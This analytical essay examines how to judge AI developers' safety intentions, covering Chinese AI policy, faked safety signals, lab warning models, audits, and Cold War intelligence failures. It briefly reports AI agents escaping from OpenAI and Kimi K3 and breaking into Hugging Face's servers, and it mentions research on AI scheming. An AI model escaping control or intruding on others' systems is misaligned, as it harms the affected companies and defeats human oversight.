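On the most alarming reading, China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with little regard for safety. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, calls AGI a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning and says a national plan from August 2025 included AGI-linked targets. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. It argues that the Party treats these systems as tools for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition.

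Developers in a race are not necessarily careless, however. The low rate of safety reports shows that developers published little, but they may have run tests they didn't report. Kimi K3's escape isn't good evidence of national character either, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers a month earlier.

According to the second reading, China mainly wants to apply AI throughout its economy. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, argues this in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Lu contrasts an American path centred on the best models with a Chinese one centred on computing networks, data and industrial uses. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI.

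This contradicts the Jamestown Foundation, but the disagreement may be partly about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so the same target can be read as a plan for superhuman machines or for adaptable software. The two sources also cover different levels of government, since the Jamestown Foundation relies partly on initiatives by Beijing and the provinces.

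People who want opposite policies support the second reading, which makes it more believable. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a hawkish American commentary, holds that China is competing to spread AI cheaply rather than to build the best, and considers this a route to global control. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing recommends much the same approach. He wants China to win markets in third countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality, at a loss if necessary. A developer following that advice would have reason to hurry even if it had no interest in AGI.

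Thorbecke holds the third reading, that safety is becoming a higher priority in China. She expects the trend to fall short but gives a reason to take it seriously, since a government preoccupied with control has little incentive to tolerate machines that nobody controls. Foreigners could miss this motive if they assumed that concern about AI must come from the same fears as their own. But a government can worry about runaway AI and still think it manageable, in which case it will accept more of the risk. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

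These readings can be true of different people. A ministry may want factory robots while DeepSeek pursues AGI and Tencent's safety staff gain influence. For any one developer, though, the readings lead to different predictions.

| Future evidence | Racing with little regard for safety | Mainly applications | Safety gaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce chips | Mostly ever larger training runs | Mostly running models for customers | A growing share for safety tests |
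| A dangerous test result just before launch | The launch goes ahead | The developer fixes whatever would put off customers | The developer delays, or withholds the weights |
| China's planned AI law | Exempts unreleased models | Concentrates on products and content | Covers dangerous models that only the developer uses |
| A visible American slowdown | Chinese developers try to overtake | Little changes | They slow down too, or accept inspection |

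The second reading is currently the best-supported description of national policy. The third fits the companies' latest conduct, but that evidence covers only a few months, starts from a very low base, and comes largely from one columnist. No Chinese developer has yet publicly cancelled a major launch over safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a cancellation would be much stronger evidence than another system card.

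### How American developers look from China

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (Wenquan Xiao, 2025) examined the reaction in more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. It used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining similar cases that the event did not affect. Military publications on AI increased significantly after the match, and Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power.

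Patell and Guest cite this work to show that these researchers saw private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's. DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier, so the researchers were attributing a British team's work to the American government. Xiao's evidence is about capability rather than intention, but someone who sees a company as an arm of the state will probably also interpret its launches as government policy and its safety promises as diplomacy.

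The belief that American AI companies aren't independent of the state has some basis. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's later refusal to drop its limits on military use is evidence of its independence. But the government punished it for refusing, and an analyst in Beijing might reasonably conclude that American companies can't resist the state for long.

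Americans make a similar inference about China. According to *Red Lines*, the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between state, military and private sector. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes plans by Chinese military experts to use DeepSeek throughout the armed forces' command systems. Those plans are stronger evidence about the military than about DeepSeek, because anyone can download the company's models without its help. A subsidy, a contract or an official order would be better evidence of a link.

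American talk of a race also sounds different from abroad. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that such language now dominates many policy discussions in Washington. Di suggests that Americans fear China will reach a sudden breakthrough to superhuman AI because they are seeking one themselves, in effect accusing them of mirror-imaging. But he explains the difference by saying that disbelief in gods lies deep in Chinese bones, and so makes the opposite mistake of treating foreigners as a different kind of mind. His explanation also fits badly with DeepSeek, which he acknowledges is pursuing general-purpose AI.

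The reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how a signal of restraint can look like a threat. Americans mostly discussed his call to slow down. But he also urged Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quoted his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. An editorial in the same state-backed newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (*China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

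Readers in Beijing could reasonably see an attempt to hold China back, since Amodei had openly proposed one. But that motive doesn't explain why Anthropic also promised unconditionally to let outside evaluators into its offices, which does nothing to slow China.

The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that on 14 September China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering. The ministry was responding to an essay that described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger, and rejecting that claim is compatible with worrying about loss of control. On the same day, TC260 published its framework with the passage on self-improving AI. Someone who read only the ministry's statement would think that Chinese officials considered loss of control an imaginary danger.

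Such misreadings could make developers less safe. Patell and Guest note that a government that feels threatened by American AI may develop its own more recklessly to keep up. Xiao Qian adds that governments may increasingly mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack. In July, agents escaped from OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, a Chinese official who regarded OpenAI as part of the American state might well have suspected that Washington had ordered the attack.

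### A checklist for foreign evidence

*Translation*

- Read the whole sentence in the original, or ask two translators who don't know what the analyst hopes to find.
- Check the words that have two meanings, especially 安全 and 通用人工智能.

*Sources*

- Identify who is speaking. A law, a standards committee's guidance, a newspaper editorial and a professor's essay carry different authority, even if the state funds all four.
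- Look for the same passage in earlier editions before calling it new.
- Trace a report about a company to the company's own document, and test the model if its weights are public.

*Links between state and company*

- Name the link, such as ownership, a subsidy, a contract or an order, and say which decisions it could affect.
- Find a case in which the company and the government wanted different things, and see who gave way.
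- Apply the same test to a developer at home. If "takes military money and talks about winning" proves state control in one country, it proves it in the other.

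## How signals are faked and how to test them

An analyst can translate a statement correctly, trace it to the right speaker, and still be deceived by it. Once observers rely on a kind of evidence, developers have a reason to produce it whether or not it is true. Their methods range from plain lies to accurate statements that leave a false impression.

### Ways to mislead

The simplest way to fake a signal is to lie, for example by claiming that a model passed a test the developer never ran. This is risky because the claim has one clear meaning and a former employee or a court can expose it. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Sarita Rosenstock compares such a lie to selling 2 kg of rice as 5 kg. The buyer stops trusting that seller but still knows what "5 kg" means, and labels become useless only if many sellers cheat.

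Vague promises are safer for the sender. Rosenstock notes that sellers can get away with small changes more easily when the unit is a "bushel" than when it is a kilogram. Similarly, a developer that called six weeks of tests "extensive testing" last year and uses the phrase for two weeks of tests this year hasn't clearly lied. If nobody objects, the phrase gradually comes to mean less.

Selective disclosure misleads people using only true statements. A company may advertise a good score on one safety measure and omit bad scores on related ones. This can work because listeners normally assume that a speaker has included whatever matters. In theory, the omission should itself suggest that the missing scores are bad. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom that buyers will assume the worst about a firm that could prove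 its quality and doesn't. The best firms therefore disclose, which makes the next best look bad until they disclose too, and so on down to the worst.

The argument works only if observers know that the developer has the evidence, and they can't tell from a missing safety report whether the developer ran the test. Requiring every developer to run the same test would therefore make silence more informative, even if none had to publish the results.

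Another method is to imitate a demanding act with little effort. Some harmless frogs have the bright colours of poisonous ones, and predators avoid them too. A healthy gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a weak gazelle can't do. Rosenstock uses *fakeability* to describe how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what the signal is supposed to show. A developer can imitate an outside audit by inviting friendly testers for three days and forbidding them to publish. It can also pass its own claims through a university, so that they seem to come from disinterested researchers. A competent safety team is harder to fake when an outside tester may ask for any experiment and expect the results by the next day.

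Developers can also improve their results on whatever observers score. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Rosenstock's example is a British colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A scorecard that counts safety reports will similarly lead developers to produce more reports without necessarily improving safety.

A signal can lose its meaning even if nobody tries to game it. Rosenstock observes that university essays became much weaker evidence of learning once ChatGPT could write them. Similarly, a long safety report used to suggest that people had worked on it for weeks, but a language model can now draft one in an afternoon, so the raw test results deserve more attention than the page count. A delay is also weaker evidence of caution when the developer is so far ahead that it loses little by waiting.

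All these methods make a developer look more careful than it is. But a developer might also feign recklessness to make a rival give way. Suppose the rival loses 2 if it slows down, gains 3 if it races and the developer backs off, and loses 20 if both race. If $q$ is the probability it gives to the developer racing regardless, it slows down when

$$3(1 - q) - 20q < -2$$

which means when $q$ is above about 22%. A careful developer that would really back off therefore gains by convincing the rival otherwise, perhaps by boasting that nothing will delay its next model. The bluff could easily backfire. It would alarm regulators and safety staff, and a careful rival might respond by cutting its own precautions, as in the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. An observer who hears such boasts should check whether the developer is still running its tests.

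### Why a true warning can look like a trick

AI labs may also distrust a rival's honest warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. The lab that receives the evidence may suspect that it exaggerates the risk, because the sender can gain ground if the receiver stops to deal with a danger.

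An example with invented numbers, not the model's, shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose the rival starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, and a lab that finds a real danger sends a warning 90% of the time. If the rival thinks labs send a warning by mistake in only 5% of cases where there is no real danger, a warning raises the probability to 67%. If it thinks they send one in 60% of those cases to gain an advantage, the same warning raises the probability to only 14%, even if the sender is honest.

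The model's first result is a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to trigger coordinated action.

For example, suppose a lab would lose 100 in an accident and could prevent it by spending 10 on a safety project. A lab that does the project while its rival keeps racing loses a further 30. The project is therefore worthwhile at any accident risk above 10% if both labs do it, but only above 40% if one does it alone. After a warning that the risk is 25%, two racing labs would keep racing. Two labs that had already started their projects would have reason to continue, provided each expected the other to resume racing if it quit.

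The second result is that labs can undermine trust in shared evidence if they disclose it selectively to make a warning seem more severe. Suppose a lab shows its rival two alarming test results, and each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the lab ran only those two tests, the chance that both are false alarms is 1 in 400. If it ran twenty and picked out the alarming ones, the chance of at least two false alarms is about 26%. A rival that doesn't know how many tests were run has to allow for such selection, even when the lab has hidden nothing. Labs could reduce this problem by registering their tests with a third party before running them.

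A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. One likely reason is that a lab would then expect to lose by faking. Suppose a lab gains 10 if the rival believes a false warning and loses 20 if the rival exposes it. On average, the lab loses by faking once the chance of exposure passes one in three. The leading lab may therefore be least credible when its warning is most needed, because it may discover a danger in a model that its rivals are a year away from building, and they will have nothing of their own to test. Letting a rival's engineers, or an evaluator they trust, repeat the test on the leader's model would help, but the leader would have to reveal some of its secrets.

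*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also assesses whether labs could game current warning systems. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. That safety case is about AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

Even an accident that everyone can see may not slow a winner-takes-all race. Tan's investment-timing model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), predicts that a limited disaster would have little effect unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. If a developer rates its own chances above its rival's, the disaster could speed the race up.

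### Warnings that benefit the companies giving them

After the September calls to slow down, many critics suspected a trick. Atal Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, accused corporations of orchestrating a panic to invite regulation that protects existing power structures rather than the public. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) had already listed ways companies could profit from talk of extinction. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, attracts investment and gives executives a large say in the rules. Those rules may burden smaller competitors without covering products that pose no extinction risk.

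Others pointed to the timing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the companies may have had something to gain in the coming congressional elections and share listings. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance or the use of AI in war. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that cheaper Chinese models were eroding the American companies' commercial edge. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) objected that the same companies were still adding computing power and launching models.

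Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar point about Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to help keep AI beneficial, two years before critics first called his warnings a ploy.

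This is good evidence that many of these people are sincere. It is weaker evidence about why a company publicises its fears in a particular month, since an executive can believe something for thirteen years and still choose a profitable time to publicise it. Sincere people can also be wrong. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders mean what they say but doesn't think that is a reason for anyone else to believe them. He says that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to one intellectual movement, the Rationalists, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. The survey partly addresses this concern because it covered researchers who presented papers at large AI conferences.

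People who trust AI companies' warnings and people who dismiss them sometimes confuse whether a warning is profitable, whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true. Suppose a company would warn the public 90% of the time if its technology were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were not, because warnings help it either way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the warning is nearly worthless as evidence. An observer who thought the danger 20% likely before the warning should still think it about 20% likely, not less. The fact that companies profit from calling AI dangerous is therefore no reason to conclude that it is safe.

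Observers can learn more about why a company warns of AI's dangers when sincerity and self-interest would lead it to act differently. A company using fear to hold back competitors would prefer rules that are expensive for small firms and easy for itself. One that feared its own models would accept rules that could block its next launch, and would keep warning after its shares were listed, when bad news could lower their price. Anthropic's lobbying in California and Congress is mixed evidence about which kind of rules it prefers.

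None of this settles whether the danger is real. The best evidence on that is a specific result that unaffiliated researchers can reproduce, and once they do, the company's motive hardly matters.

### Five tests of one claim

In late September 2026, OpenAI responded to the charge of self-interest by saying it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois made the claim to the Associated Press, according to ABC News. Five tests, applied in order, help decide how much weight to give such a claim.

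1. *Would a reckless developer do the same?* It would certainly say the same, since critics were accusing OpenAI of talking about danger without slowing down. It might even pause for technical reasons. The claim didn't specify which models OpenAI had paused, for how long, or what would let it restart.
2. *Who can check it?* OpenAI's staff can, and so can anyone with access to its computing records. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators such access, which would make the claim checkable if they could publish what they found. The public can't see a training run stop.
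3. *What does it cost to keep up?* The cost of a pause rises each week if rivals continue. But OpenAI could use the chips to serve customers or train smaller models in the meantime, so a pause of a few days would cost little and one of several months could cost a great deal.
4. *Do independent sources agree?* OpenAI's representatives also told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google. This is the same company speaking again. Confirmation from either rival would count for more, as would a statement from an evaluator or a cloud supplier.
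5. *Does the conduct continue when attention fades?* OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it may have trained that model before the pause. Because OpenAI gave no end date, outsiders can't tell whether it restarted early. A dated notice of when training resumed, and why, would have helped.

The claim does badly on the first two tests, which matter most because they determine whether the others can reveal anything. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI had stopped an important training run for at least a month over safety. If OpenAI would issue the statement 90% of the time after such a pause and 40% of the time after a shorter or purely technical pause, or none, the statement raises that probability to 49%. It is even weaker evidence that OpenAI is a careful developer, because public pressure could make a reckless company pause too. The cancellation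 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed a day after the article appeared, is better evidence because anyone could see that the model didn't launch in October.

### What outsiders cannot see

Some strategists think rivals can watch each other well enough to base national security on it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. The expectation of sabotage would then discourage such bids. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that states could see enough:

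- Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come faster than anyone could detect it and respond.
- The work takes place at many companies and sites.
- Spying to monitor a rival resembles spying to steal from it, so it may provoke the conflict that the monitoring was meant to prevent.

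Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that needs few chips. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false reports that it was behind, while a company looking for investors usually has reason to exaggerate its progress.

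The critique concedes that security at Western labs is lax and that open Chinese models reveal a good deal. The disagreement is therefore about whether observation would be accurate and fast enough, and it mainly concerns capability. Willingness to cut corners is much harder to observe because it doesn't require infrastructure that outsiders can see. Public evidence can't show the result of an unpublished test, the safeguards on a model that only employees use, or what a chief executive would do if a rival pulled six months ahead, which even the executive may not know. Rosenstock recommends looking for signals closely tied to reliable conduct instead of trying to detect intentions.

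### What audits and verification would add

An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a developer finished its tests before a launch, or whether a paused training run really stopped. Several methods might make such checks possible even between governments that distrust each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international agreement restricting AI development, describes one in its *Summary* (2026). A program monitors a chip's memory use and power consumption to tell whether the chip is training a model, without reading the data. Another proposal would record coded fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that auditors could later check the owner's account of what the chips were doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists hardware that would let companies and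 states prove they are keeping their commitments as an area that still needs research.

MIRI reports that a developer could exceed the highest training threshold in current regulation, 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with less than $4 billion of hardware split into units too small to trigger monitoring. Human sources would help to detect this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines more than twenty ways to check compliance, and MIRI singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology. Such protection would also make employees' silence more reassuring, which matters after the dismissals at OpenAI.

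Audits don't remove the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an accord with the White House that commits AI labs to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the audits can reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Good audit results are therefore evidence that a developer runs its tests, but not that it will slow down.

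How quickly an audit exposes a breach also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can't sustain a slow pace if racing poses too little danger to them, however quickly they detect breaches. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain it only if each would discover the other's breach within a critical time. If the danger is high enough, they can sustain it regardless of the delay. Both firms racing is still a possible outcome in all three cases.

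Partial transparency can make an agreement harder to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but are unsure whether the other is rational enough to stop. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either do the same or both stop at once. Better monitoring then tempts each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop, which can prevent them from both stopping at once. Stopping together becomes possible again only when detection is so fast that neither firm gains by waiting. A government that pays for quarterly audits when daily monitoring is needed could therefore make an agreement to stop less likely.

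## What past intelligence judgments of intentions got right and wrong

Forecasts about how AI developers will treat safety have almost no track record. Governments have judged each other's intentions for much longer, and official inquiries and declassified papers sometimes show what their analysts knew, what they concluded, and where they went wrong.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. In CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), dated 19 September, American analysts judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They considered whether the Soviets would also send medium-range nuclear missiles, and decided that this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show far more willingness to take risks than the Soviet Union had ever displayed.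 Their prediction, which they based on an estimate of Soviet risk appetite, was proved wrong on 14 October, when an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA board that produced the estimate, admits in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that it was wrong but defends the reasoning. The analysts had no direct evidence of missiles when they wrote it. Over six months, observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have pointed to strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have raised the alarm, but none of those arrived before 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved the observers wrong.

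Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on the Soviet record of caution in earlier crises. They also assumed that Soviet leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro, and concluded that the Soviets would not take such a risk so close to the United States. Kent wrote that his colleagues "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), an article in the CIA's journal, finds that the main failure was an assumption about what Soviet leaders knew, which nobody seems to have checked. Khrushchev expected that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles in Cuba were working, so he thought he could avoid the danger that was supposed to deter him. Kent had guessed that the Soviets thought American resolve had weakened, but Smith cites historical work showing that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared losing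 Cuba. Someone trying to avoid a loss may take a risk that they would refuse for a possible gain, so a record of caution in other situations can mislead.

Kent's defence is partly convincing. If the analysts had put the chance of missiles at 10%, one deployment would not have proved them wrong. But they gave no number, and they didn't warn readers how much their judgment depended on an unverified assumption. The CIA's director, John McCone, deserves credit for predicting the missiles in August, but one correct prediction can't show that his way of reasoning was generally better.

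Kent also objected to two popular remedies, worst-case analysis and role-playing. He argued that analysts who always describe the worst case will either bore their readers or frighten them into bad decisions. He also recalled an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staffed partly by former Communists. They produced impeccable Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

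### Israel before October 1973

Israeli military intelligence had much better evidence in autumn 1973, when it had to judge whether Egypt and Syria would attack. Both armies were massing near the front lines. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Israel's prime minister in late September, and in early October the families of Soviet advisers suddenly began leaving both countries. Egypt said its troop movements were an exercise. On 5 October, Israeli analysts listed many of the warning signs in one document and still rated the chance of an Egyptian attack as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

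The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed "the conception", a belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The belief had a reasonable basis, because Israel had good secret information about Egyptian leaders' earlier thinking. But by late 1972 President Sadat had settled on a more limited war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli analysts still assumed Egypt would wait for the aircraft, which was a condition of the old plan.

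The conception also let them explain away each warning sign separately. If an exercise would produce most of the signs together, the signs are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, just as similar moves by several companies reveal less about each company's intentions if one regulator told them all to act. But the signs were still some evidence of an attack, and even a modest chance of one would probably have justified calling up reserves earlier.

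An earlier alarm made matters worse. In the spring of 1973, Israel had taken expensive precautions against an attack that didn't come. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had doubted the danger then and seemed to have been right. Forecasters often can't tell whether an alarm was false or the other side merely postponed its plans.

### RYAN and Able Archer, 1981–84

The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake, looking so hard for signs of an attack that it risked seeing one that wasn't there. In 1981 the KGB began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect American preparations for a surprise strike. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a later KGB catalogue of 292 warning signs, including many about buildings in Washington and one about the White House parking lot.

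KGB officers knew that such a list could mislead them. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a talk between East German intelligence and a KGB general, Shapkin. Shapkin wanted to keep only the signs indispensable to a surprise attack. About a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not require many of the other preparations on the list. The KGB also withheld the list from its officers abroad and instead gave them assignments based on it, partly to avoid boilerplate reports.

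A useful list of warning signs must also account for how often each sign appears when no attack is coming. If each of 292 signs has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about 15 will appear on average, and an analyst who doesn't know this could easily mistake them for an emergency. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how his station's replies to Moscow's requests reinforced the fears that had prompted those requests.

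In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. NATO was not planning an attack, but historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought it was. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode includes an account by Leonard Perroots, who was then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, possibly with more than a hundred armed aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes. Perroots's commander asked whether to raise the real American alert level, and Perroots advised against it because the evidence was insufficient. A month later he learned that other Soviet units had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known.

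In May and August 1984, American analysts wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed hundreds of documents, conducted more than 75 interviews and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The National Security Archive, which campaigned for the report's release, quotes the report as finding that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer".

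*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses Soviet-side archives to argue that the board was wrong. It finds that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise. Wolf's note supports this finding, since the KGB did not set up a central division for the programme until July 1984. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by the time of the exercise, had told East Germany's security chief in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. By contrast, the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* takes the continued work on RYAN as evidence that Soviet anxiety went beyond propaganda. The State Department's historians consider the question unresolved.

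The alert is well documented, but air commanders can take precautions without their political leaders expecting an attack. Andropov's remark is useful evidence about his general outlook, though he made it more than two years before the exercise. The Soviet military was probably nervous, but the evidence that the leadership expected an imminent attack is weak.

Even if Miles is right, the American analysts were too confident in 1984. They admitted that they were unsure how Soviet leaders made decisions and had not been able to study in detail how those leaders might have read recent NATO exercises. The board criticised them for explaining away awkward facts and not telling readers what would follow if they were wrong. It also conceded that it had information the analysts had lacked, notably from Gordievsky, who fled to Britain in 1985.

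### The biological weapons that America gave up

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and began turning one of its laboratories over to cancer research. The programme had really ended, but many Soviet officials believed or claimed that it had moved to universities and private companies. Some time between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet government decided to create a new biological weapons programme. It became the largest in the world and ran for about 20 years, in violation of a treaty that the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

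*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives several reasons for this disbelief. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money. Officials also assumed that American publications worked like Soviet ones. In 1970 an American military journal printed an article about weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would have meant the government approved of the idea.

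Some influential people also had reasons to encourage the disbelief. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering and apparently realised that the leadership was more willing to pay for weapons than for medicines. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, had colleagues who thought his programme was useless. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the truth. If so, the false claim would have been a convenient argument for them rather than a misjudgment.

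The United States also gave the sceptics false evidence. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how US intelligence used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, to pass on reports that the United States still had a hidden programme. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg contend that such stories may have encouraged Soviet work on biological weapons, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). At the least, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing the same. It is harder to say whether the deception affected the original decision, since Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have wanted the programme anyway.

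The renunciation was a weaker signal of intent than it seems, because the United States sacrificed little. It had nuclear weapons and considered biological ones of little military use. Destroying old stocks also couldn't prove that no new laboratory existed elsewhere. A developer that publicly closes a risky project has the same difficulty proving that it isn't running another, particularly if it has spread rumours about secret projects to worry its competitors.

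### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

From the autumn of 2021, the American and British governments warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They had evidence of Russian war plans and of troops gathering at the border, and, unusually, they published some of what they knew. In January 2022 Britain accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly government in Kyiv. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, and Russia invaded six days later.

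French and German officials had seen the same build-up but doubted that a full invasion would follow, and Ukraine's president had publicly played down the danger, partly to prevent panic. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. They were right about the expense, but Putin apparently expected a quick victory, so it didn't deter him. Kent's analysts had made the same mistake with Khrushchev, judging his decision by its real risks rather than by the risks he perceived.

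Allies were also harder to persuade in 2022 because they remembered how wrong the US and British governments had been about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Neither government could reveal its best sources, so allies had to decide how far to trust the two governments.

The Americans were much less accurate about how the war would go. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later told Congress that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. This error may have helped the Americans predict the invasion, because an attack by Putin would have seemed more likely to anyone who expected Russia to win easily.

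### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Such cases are too few and too varied to show how officials usually judge intentions. Yarhi-Milo looked for patterns in more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

Political leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions. British ministers paid attention to Hitler's tone and mood, and sometimes gave his private assurances more weight than Germany's past actions. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims had changed. Other officials hardly changed their views. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, continued to see the Soviet Union as expansionist despite Gorbachev's major concessions. Carter's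 secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan.

Intelligence services concentrated on weapons and troops, which they had the staff and methods to count. In April 1938 the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. American estimates were sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred intentions from those estimates.

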